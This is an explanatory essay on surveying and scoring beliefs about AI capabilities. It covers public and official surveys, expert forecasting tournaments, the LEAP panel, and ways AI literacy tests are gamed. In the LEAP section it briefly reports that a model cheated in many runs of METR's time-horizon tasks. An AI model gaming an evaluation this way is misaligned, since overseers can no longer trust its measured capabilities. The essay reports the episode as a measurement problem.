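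Some of the explanations in Kelley and colleagues' study support Mishra's worry that people trust chatbots because they picture them looking up facts. One respondent never checked results because AI tools "provide responses from existing data available on the web", and another trusted them because they had access to the entire internet. Others followed the chatbot's links to web sources before relying on an answer. The Searchlight data are public, so an analyst could test Mishra's idea by checking whether people who chose the database answer were also less likely to know what a hallucination is.

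### Recognising what could go wrong

Pollsters can also describe a situation and see which problems people notice. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios, loosely based on real incidents, about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a cook asks for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts. In another, Waso cites a nonexistent local law that supposedly entitles a homeowner to move a boundary fence by two feet. Each scenario illustrates one of 12 failure modes, which are recurring ways that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, cause harm.

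The researchers gave 960 American adults one scenario each. Some read only the beginning and described something that could go wrong. The others also read about a failure and judged how likely it was to happen in the real world.

Eight specialists in responsible AI checked the scenarios beforehand, four to each one. Each specialist picked the failure modes that best explained the outcome, then read the researchers' own explanation and rated their agreement with it. At least three of the four agreed for 21 of the 24 scenarios. This is useful evidence that the scenarios illustrate the intended failures, although people are more likely to agree with an explanation they are shown than to reach it themselves. The specialists didn't establish how often each failure happens, so Li and colleagues have no answer key for the likelihood ratings.

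When people had to think of a problem themselves, 26.7 per cent of answers mentioned hallucination and 27.8 per cent mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Few mentioned malicious use or the way companies collect training data. Li and colleagues conclude that people are often unaware of failures that begin before anyone types a question. But they only asked respondents to name something that could go wrong, and someone whose first thought was, sensibly, a false answer might have known of other problems. Asking people for as many problems as possible, and then showing them a list, would separate what they don't know from what doesn't come to mind first.

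The participants were also unusually experienced with AI. About 93 per cent used at least one generative AI tool, and 85 per cent used ChatGPT, while a Pew survey found that 34 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Li and colleagues present the study as a first test of their instrument and do not claim that the sample represents the country.

People's likelihood ratings look reasonable where we can judge them by common sense. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays thought it very likely, while only one person thought it very likely that Waso would answer a request for a summary with gibberish. These results are rough because only about 20 people read each version of a scenario.

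The scenarios could be turned into a test of how accurately people judge what AI can do. An investigator could give a current chatbot the nut-allergy request several hundred times, with slight variations, and score people's answers against the failure rate. This would work for scenarios about a chatbot's replies but not for those about human conduct, such as students cheating, because running the chatbot can't show how often people misuse it.

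### When the public and practitioners disagree

A poll of specialists may seem to provide the correct answers for judging a poll of the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners, people who research or develop AI. It found that 74 per cent of the public strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32 per cent of practitioners.

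This gap doesn't show that the public underestimates AI. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative, while other people expect intention and experience. If so, the groups may agree about what the systems produce but disagree about what "creative" means. Practitioners usually know the systems better, but many also earn their living from them. Other questions have no factually correct answer. For instance, 31 per cent of practitioners and 4 per cent of the public thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent, which is a disagreement about fairness.

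The samples are another reason for caution. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site. They excluded practitioners who rated either their general or their technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5, but self-ratings are a weak way to identify people who know a lot. Filtering left 76 of the original 102 participants.

Better samples would solve only part of the problem. Loakman and Lin cite a larger Pew survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published AI research. The researchers were considerably more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on medicine, education and the economy, but nobody can yet tell whether either group's expectations are right. A study could measure which group is more accurate by asking both to make the same predictions about an AI system, then running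 the system and scoring their answers.

### What surveys of officials have asked

Officials' beliefs about AI matter more than most people's because officials can pass laws based on mistaken beliefs. Local, state and federal policymakers answered questions about AI in three recent American surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What the published results cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | 524 and 504 local elected officials | 2022 and 2023 | Expected effects of AI, support for policies, feeling informed |
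| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 state legislative offices | Late 2021 to early 2022 | Views on risks and regulation, and whom to consult |
| Penta Group | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | 2026 | How much they use AI and whether it influences them |

The published results from these surveys show what officials want, expect and do. They don't show whether officials know what current AI systems can do, because none of them score officials' beliefs against correct answers.

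The closest that surveys come to measuring officials' understanding is a self-rating. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked local officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI. About 30 per cent said yes, and a little over half said no (the paper gives both 52 and 54 per cent). These answers may not reflect actual understanding, since officials who know little about AI may feel informed and those who know more may say no because they see the difficulties. The answers still suggest that many officials would welcome training.

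Most of the other questions were about the effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. For example, 83 per cent of officials expected more surveillance and 69 per cent expected more misinformation. Nobody can check these expectations for many years, and even then it will be hard to say how much of any change was due to AI. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 per cent in the wave before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to 55 per cent in the wave after. This could mean that they had learned more about AI or that they had seen more alarming news.

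Six in ten federal policymakers use AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, a news report on data from the consultancy Penta Group. The share who say that AI informs their perspective on a topic rose from 17 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. This makes it more important to know whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Frequent use isn't evidence that they can, just as it wasn't for regular users in the Searchlight poll.

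### Who answers for an official

Few politicians answer surveys. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 state legislators and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of just under 2 per cent. The sample resembled the full population in sex, time in office and the share from lower chambers, though 65 per cent were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all legislators. But these comparisons don't cover knowledge of AI, which matters most here. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in AI than those who don't, and may know more about it.

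Suppose 60 per cent of the 129 legislators who replied had answered a factual question correctly. Without knowing how the other 7,226 would have answered, the most we could say is that the share for all legislators was somewhere between 1 and 99 per cent. The extremes are absurd, but weighting the answers by party or sex would narrow the range only if legislators who replied knew about as much as those of the same party and sex who didn't.

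An aide may also have filled in the questionnaire. Jacobson and colleagues describe their participants as 129 "legislative offices" but attribute the answers to legislators. Penta's survey combines policymakers with senior staff. Congress has only 535 voting members, so they could make up at most about a quarter of its 2,060 respondents. Staff are worth surveying because they often write the briefings and draft the bills. But a legislator who relies on a briefing to vote may have very different beliefs from the person who wrote it, so researchers should ask who is answering and report the two groups separately.

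Officials may also give the answer that suits their politics. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Hatz and colleagues found that the parties differed more over policies than over AI's expected effects, which suggests that officials' answers don't always follow party lines. A factual question could still become political if it bears on a current bill. For example, an official who wants the police to use facial recognition has a reason to say that it works well in a crowd, even if they doubt it.

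Researchers could look for this by pairing tasks that are about equally difficult to predict, one politically sensitive, such as matching faces from security cameras, and one neutral, such as reading handwritten forms. If the parties differ widely on the first and hardly at all on the second, some officials are probably answering politically, or at least getting their information from partisan sources. Anonymity would also help, because officials have little reason to defend a position when nobody will know who answered.

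### Hearing transcripts

Researchers can study what officials have already said in public, which avoids low survey response rates. Jacobson and colleagues' account of a 2019 hearing in Idaho shows both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. Legislators were considering a bill on risk-assessment software, which courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters argued that the software could be racially biased. Representative Hartgen replied that the systems did not take race or nationality into account. The bill's sponsor, Representative Chaney, said there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor."

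An analyst could check both statements against the documentation of the tools in use at the time. Hartgen's statement could be literally true and still misleading, since a program can produce racially unequal results without using race as an input. Chaney's could be false if the tool's maker had published its method instead of keeping it secret.

To turn such remarks into a measure, researchers could extract every statement about what a particular system can do. Two people could independently record each statement's system, task, claimed reliability and date, and their level of agreement would show whether the method was reliable. Someone who doesn't know the speaker's party could then judge each claim against the evidence available on that date. Many remarks would have to be left out because they name no system or are really questions to a witness.

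But speakers in a hearing choose what to emphasise in order to persuade their colleagues. When the argument about bias met resistance in Idaho, the bill's supporters turned to transparency, though they may have believed both arguments, and the legislature passed an amended version unanimously. Legislators may also read out questions that their staff wrote, and those who know least may stay silent. Transcripts are therefore best for finding false claims that have reached the lawmaking process, but they can't show how common belief in those claims is among legislators as a whole.

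Legislators' votes are an even worse guide to their understanding of AI. Some Colorado legislators who opposed regulating AI in insurance pricing in 2021 supported a bill regulating facial recognition a year later. The two bills raised different questions about race, business and privacy, so neither vote shows what a legislator thought the software could do.

### Short tests during training

Training courses may offer the best chance to test officials directly, because the participants are already present and have a reason to find out what they don't know. A legislature could begin its course by asking participants to predict whether the chatbot on its computers can do certain office tasks, such as summarising a ten-page bill without leaving out an amendment, naming the existing law that the bill would change, or telling whether a constituent used AI to write a letter. Shortly before the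 course, the trainers would run the chatbot on each task many times and drop any task with a borderline result.

Hatz and colleagues kept their survey short by giving each official a random selection of the questions, such as five out of fifteen on policy. A trainer could do the same with a bank of 48 tasks, giving 12 to each participant. With 100 participants, the average score would have a margin of error of roughly ±3 or 4 percentage points, precise enough to show whether the group did much better than guessing. Only 25 people would answer each task, so the share who got it right would have a margin of about ±20 points. Twelve answers are also far too few to rank individuals.

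That last limit may make the test easier for officials to accept. An opponent could use a politician's low score, and in some places a journalist might be able to obtain it through a public-records request. Trainers can still learn which beliefs to correct first if they record only whether each person is an elected member or an aide, and not their names. They should give the test before the first lesson, because later results would also reflect what the course had taught. A compulsory course would also give a fairer picture than a voluntary one, which would attract many of the same people who answer emails about AI.

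## How accurate are AI experts, and how can their beliefs be scored?

Trainers who test officials' understanding of AI often get the answer key from AI experts. They can't use the same key to test the experts themselves, because the scores would mostly measure how much the experts agree with one another. To measure experts' accuracy, researchers have to compare their beliefs with something the experts did not decide, such as how a system performs when run or what has happened by a certain date.

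### Knowing the present and forecasting the future

Experts can be right about what AI systems can do now and wrong about what they will do later, or the reverse. Suppose Mei and Tomas both say there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to complete routine tax returns without help by 2030. Mei thinks current systems already get eight returns in ten right but are improving slowly. Tomas thinks they get three in ten right but are improving fast. An investigator could find out who is right about the present by running a current system on a few hundred returns. The result in 2030 wouldn't show which of them was right, because they made the same forecast.

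The prediction tasks that researchers have given to the public would also work for testing what experts know about current systems. Researchers would need to write new items, because an expert may remember how a system did on a published benchmark.

To score a forecast, researchers need a question with a deadline and a clear way to decide the outcome, and an answer that includes probabilities. Experts won't necessarily do well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But it also notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, and that experts could use similar trends in AI.

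### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asking 169 people for forecasts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent in a year of an American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. They did so by predicting geopolitical events, not progress in AI.

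By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
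| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we treat the olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that an uninformative forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

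The experts' lead disappeared across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

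This comparison with simple rules covers all the subjects in the tournament, so it doesn't show that extending a trend line would have beaten experts on the AI questions. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks.

The climate questions give another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, the experts even more than the superforecasters. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have understood AI better, but general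 optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern.

### Why four right answers prove little

The last column of the table can be used to show how much the AI results tell us about the two groups. On the olympiad question, for example, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

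2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Someone who started out finding the two groups' views equally credible should then favour the experts' views by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes were closely related. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and a model that gets better at mathematical reasoning is likely to do better on MATH, at the olympiad and on part of MMLU. If this faster improvement explains all four results, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1.

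A standard formula puts this more generally. If a person's errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Even 100 questions with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about nine. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), who review ways of identifying skilled forecasters, suggest that a tournament may need 100 or more questions with known outcomes to produce sufficiently reliable scores. A test of AI experts would need questions spread over hardware, robotics, medicine, business and law as well as benchmarks, or it would mostly reward people who guessed right about the speed of language models.

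There is separate evidence that forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Steinhardt tracked forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Results on benchmarks such as MATH were at the far upper end of the ranges that AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This suggests that specialists can learn from their mistakes. The 2022 tournament also included MATH, so the two studies partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

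Experts also sometimes overestimate AI. In METR's 2025 trial, economists and machine learning experts predicted that AI tools would make software developers much faster, but the tools slowed them down. An expert can underestimate next year's benchmark scores and overestimate how much this year's products help at work, so a single average score for "optimism about AI" would hide both mistakes.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

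Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions will be settled within a year or two, so its researchers can build the long record that the tournament lacked.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey, run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, that asked experts to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

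There were only 15 problems, so this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from GPT-5.2 solving five of them, when the previous leaders had solved one each. Those leaders had not all solved the same problem, and together they had solved three. The question also depends on the best score by any model, which can rise partly through luck as more models attempt a small set of problems. A forecaster has to allow for that as well as for real improvement. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but the result overstates how much the technology had surprised them.

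In the panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest time horizon, at 80 per cent success, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives each group's median forecast and the year by which each group thought a model had an even chance of reaching eight hours.

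| Group | 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Eight hours reached by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two medians, with more than seven months to go.

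The median expert's forecast implied that the recent acceleration in time horizons would not last. It had the record rising from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had first measured for the years since 2019. If the record had instead doubled every four months, as more recent data suggested, it would have reached about 6.4 hours. METR estimated both rates from 50 per cent horizons, but it finds very similar trends at 80 per cent.

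It is harder to say how the bet is going. At the start of September 2026, METR's public page for these tasks still listed the May result as its latest. METR (2026) had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks in June, but the model cheated in so many runs that the result depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added far longer tasks, so its figures aren't comparable with the panel's forecasts. The figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is therefore only a minimum for 2026.

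The small differences between the groups' forecasts mean little, because the superforecasters' median is only 17 per cent above the public's, while ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the people who tried METR's tasks and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The public's much later date for eight-hour tasks is a more meaningful disagreement.

One median and one outcome can't show whether someone forecasts well, because even perfectly calibrated medians will be too low half the time. It helps to ask for a range too. In January 2026, for example, Cotra predicted that METR's longest 50 per cent horizon, a different measure from the panel's, would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40. By March, Cotra thought it would be over 100. If so, the outcome will be in the top 20 per cent of Cotra's January forecast. That can happen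 once to a good forecaster, but someone whose outcomes fall in the top 20 per cent half the time is underestimating AI.

### How the wording changes the answer

The panel's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. It asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario. Readers objected, and *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, records the correction that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose "rapid".

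The difference matters because people with very different beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose two experts each try to give the average share they expect.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress will be rapid | 23% | 5% |
| Share of panellists choosing "rapid" if it is | 100% | 80% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 0% | 20% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23% |

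A considers rapid progress more than four times as likely as B does, yet both answer 23 per cent. Some respondents probably also misread the question, as the institute had in its own summary, and gave their own probability.

The scenarios also made forecasts hard to interpret. Even "slow" progress included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs of around eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less than this still had to treat "slow" as the best match, but some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A forecast of "slow" could therefore come from someone who expected almost no further progress or a good deal of it.

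It made sense for the institute to ask about other panellists, because anyone can count votes, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A better survey would ask experts for their own probability, to show what they believe, and for the vote they expect, which researchers can score.

Another wording effect is much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of AI researchers that the project AI Impacts ran in 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't give an even chance of the full automation of every occupation until 2116. The second date is 69 years later than the first, although it should be no later if an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

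Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between tasks and occupations. A respondent may think that being a judge or a nurse involves more than a list of tasks, or that people will insist on having a human in the job. Others may have thought of easy examples when they read "task" and hard ones when they read "occupation". The gap surprised the researchers who ran the survey. A newspaper could truthfully report either date as what AI researchers expect, so each date should appear with the question wording that produced it.

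A clear question can still lead to a misleading headline. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050. The institute's heading gives a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, but that date applies only if AGI arrives this century. For an expert who gave the median answers, the chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent, and it would reach 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. The post also defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but in a footnote it must outperform the best humans.

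### Who counts as an expert

"AI expert" can mean someone who trains language models, studies their effect on wages or writes policy papers about them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 expert respondents: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That mix is reasonable for a panel that also forecasts hiring and company values, but because fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, the panel's median forecast on a programming benchmark mostly reflects the views of people outside that field. The computer scientists may not be specialists either, since someone who works on computer vision may rarely use a coding agent. Researchers can account for these differences by recording each person's field and scoring the fields separately.

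The experts who agree to take part may not be typical, just as the legislators who answered emails about AI policy may not have been. People who have thought a lot about AI timelines are more likely to enjoy a long forecasting survey, and they may expect faster progress than colleagues who ignore the invitation.

Financial interests can bias predictions in either direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* contrasts its experts with the leaders of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than the panel expected. Such predictions help companies attract investors and staff. But the leaders also see models before anyone else, so they may know something the panel doesn't.

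In another survey, the panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, and the institute called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of them doubted the milestone would mean much. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, many of the questions are about weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps a great deal, and so many AI systems take the test that one might beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits from such doubts, but they are still good reasons not to treat a forecast about a benchmark as a belief about the ability the benchmark is named after.

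Scoring forecasts can reduce the need to guess at forecasters' motives. If company leaders and independent researchers gave probabilities for the same precise questions, their records would eventually show whose forecasts deserved more weight. Executives who say only that AGI is "close" cannot build such a record.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The expert beliefs that matter most to governments are often about events decades away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes two obstacles to scoring such beliefs, slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes. Accuracy on short-range questions gives little help in choosing between optimists and pessimists about the long run, because in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term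 risks.

Researchers can score people sooner by asking them to predict what other forecasters will say. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, this identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them against events. It works because a crowd's combined forecast is usually fairly accurate. But the crowd has sometimes been badly wrong about AI progress, and this method gives no credit for being more accurate than the crowd. In the tournament, a person who expected an olympiad gold by 2025 would have earned points only for predicting that hardly anyone else expected it.

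When people disagree about the distant future, it may be more useful to find an earlier event on which their disagreement depends. METR and the institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, and the median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When the participants were told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. Much of the disagreement therefore seemed to be about whether AI would soon be able to do such projects, which evaluators can test.

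The same method failed for AI's effects on society. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when both groups supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The groups may also have imagined different scenarios, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI and the superforecasters were divided.

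With so few people, these medians could move a lot if one or two changed their minds. All eight of the pilot's "experts" had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had an advanced degree in a relevant subject or had done machine learning research. A larger survey could recruit forecasters and subject experts separately, and ask each person which result, from a test evaluators could run within a year, would most change their forecast.

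## Can these measures be gamed?

Experts who forecast next year's benchmark results have few ways to cheat, because nobody can look up the results yet. Someone taking an AI literacy test at home can guess, memorise the answers, search for them or give the whole test to a chatbot. People can game a self-report scale just by exaggerating. The damage from gaming depends mainly on what people stand to gain from a high score.

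### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers can catch some exaggeration with overclaiming items, which are questions about whether people know made-up terms. For example, an employer could ask job applicants whether they know 20 real AI terms, such as "token", and 10 invented ones, such as "tidal tokenisation".

| | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms claimed | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
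| Invented terms claimed | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.81 |

Lena claims more real terms, but Omar is better at telling real terms from invented ones. The usual measure of this ability is

d′ = z(share of real terms claimed) − z(share of invented terms claimed),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who claims invented terms as readily as real ones gets 0.

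With this correction, the employer can rank applicants only by how well they recognise AI vocabulary. Omar may still believe everything a chatbot tells him. Claiming to know an invented term isn't always dishonest, since most people in the "gavagai" study had given the meaningless word a meaning of their own. AI researchers also coin new terms constantly, so an invented one may become real before the questionnaire goes out.

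### Guessing

AICOS-S has 12 questions. According to *Items in the AICOS Long Version*, a list on the University of Würzburg's website, each question has four options and one right answer. Someone who guesses at random will therefore get 3 right on average, and often more.

| Score out of 12 | Chance of reaching it by picking at random |
|---|---|
| 4 or more | 35% |
| 5 or more | 16% |
| 6 or more | 5% |
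| 7 or more | 1.4% |
| 8 or more | 0.3% |

AICOS-S's low cut-off, which Verí gives as 4, can't separate people who know a little from people who guessed every answer. The median score of 8 does not have this problem.

People who know very little may actually do worse than random. Markus and colleagues fitted an item response model to the full 51-question AICOS with an extra parameter, c, for the chance that someone with almost no ability gets the question right:

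c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The estimated chance that someone with almost no ability would answer a question correctly (c) averaged 0.13. This is about half the 0.25 expected from random picking, perhaps because plausible wrong answers attract people who know little. At that rate, such a person would get only 1 or 2 of 12 similar questions right. These estimates are rough because probably few people in the sample had almost no ability.

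The order of the options can also make a test easier to game. In the published list, the same letter is the right answer to seven of the 12 short-form questions, so someone who always chose it would score 7, one below the median. Shuffling the options prevents this, and Jin and colleagues shuffled them when they tested GLAT.

An examiner can also subtract a third of a point for each wrong answer, so that random picking gains nothing on average. But this favours people who are willing to guess. Someone who has ruled out two options gains a third of a point on average by guessing between the other two, while an equally knowledgeable but more cautious person who leaves the question blank gets nothing. A longer test avoids this problem but takes more time. Someone picking at random has a 35 per cent chance of getting at least a third of the questions right on a 12-question test, but only an 11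 per cent chance on a 51-question test.

### Memorised answers

Three more right answers would take the median adult from 8 to 11 on AICOS-S, into roughly the top 15 per cent, and the answers are easy to find. The Würzburg list gives them next to the questions. Jin and colleagues also printed GLAT with its answers marked, and the Education University of Hong Kong's *Self-Test for AI Literacy* is a public online test adapted from GLAT. Publishing the questions lets other researchers check the answer key, but it also makes it easy to cram for the test.

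People may have already seen some of the questions without trying to cheat. Markus and colleagues adapted 12 of AICOS's 51 questions from quizzes in courses on three online learning platforms. People who took those courses may remember the answers. If they do, a researcher who uses AICOS to evaluate one of the courses will overestimate how much it taught them.

Verí writes that vocabulary recognition is "easy to coach and easy to game". A teacher can explain "prompt" and "zero-shot learning" in ten minutes without making anyone better at noticing a false page reference.

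Memorising the answer key can even make a person's beliefs about what AI can do less accurate while raising their score, because some of the answers are outdated. One AICOS question asks how to find out whether you are chatting with an AI or a human, and the answer counted as correct is to make an ironic remark, because humans understand irony better. Bogart and colleagues found that the similar question about irony in Hornberger's test was outdated, as was another that assumed humans were better than AI at proving theorems.

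Verí suggests scenarios in which one of the facts changes partway through, so the examiner can see how the person handles evidence and permissions. Practising for such a test is much closer to learning the job than memorising definitions is, although Verí acknowledges that researchers still have to validate it.

### Looking answers up

Search engines raise scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, and chatbots tend to raise them further. To discourage people from looking up answers, Markus and colleagues asked their 514 participants to promise not to use any aids and, with their consent, recorded when they left the page. The survey, which then included 107 AICOS questions, had no time limit. It took a median of 63 minutes, and people who took longer scored no higher (r = 0.00).

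If many participants had been looking up answers, the slower ones would probably have scored higher, unless they also knew less to begin with. The result is mildly reassuring, but it applies only to paid volunteers who had nothing to gain from a high score.

The answers to prediction tasks are harder to look up if the items are new. But someone with access to the AI system could give it each item before forecasting, and would score almost perfectly even if their beliefs beforehand were inaccurate. An investigator can prevent this by supervising the task or using a system that participants can't access. The second solution has a serious drawback, because it measures people's beliefs about a system they don't use.

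### When AI answers the questions

People taking these tests can now have a chatbot answer the questions. Leading models have scored around 90 per cent on MMLU since 2024, and many of its questions are harder than those in AICOS-S. With a current chatbot, almost anyone could therefore probably score close to the high cut-off of 11, losing marks mainly where the answer key is out of date. Test developers should publish how current chatbots score on their tests, so that users know what an AI-assisted result looks like.

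Even a few AI-assisted answers can distort an average. If people would average 60 per cent on their own, and 8 per cent of them use a chatbot that scores 95 per cent, the average rises to 62.8 per cent. A researcher could mistake that increase for the effect of a short course.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated how common AI assistance is by paying 250 Americans to take a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recruited through Prolific, which the developers of GLAT and AICOS also used, and through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In all but one version of the survey, they counted people as suspected AI users if they repeatedly copied and pasted text or said they had used AI.

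| Recruitment site and version of the survey | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, standard | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, twice as long | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, standard | 49 | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The difference between the two sites is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences within Prolific could be, since 8 per cent of 50 is only four people. Asking participants not to use AI may have helped, and it takes almost no effort.

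Disabling copy and paste was less successful than it looks. Xu and Malkin had to estimate AI use differently in that group, and 29 per cent of its members gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

Suspected AI users answered six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the other 153 participants. Comparing the two groups is therefore almost the same as comparing the two recruitment sites, so it can't show how using AI changed the answers.

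The suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice reading question that current chatbots answer correctly (67 per cent against 91 per cent). Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. On a multiple-choice test of AI literacy, such respondents would lower the average score, while those who used AI for every question would raise it.

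### Agents that complete whole surveys

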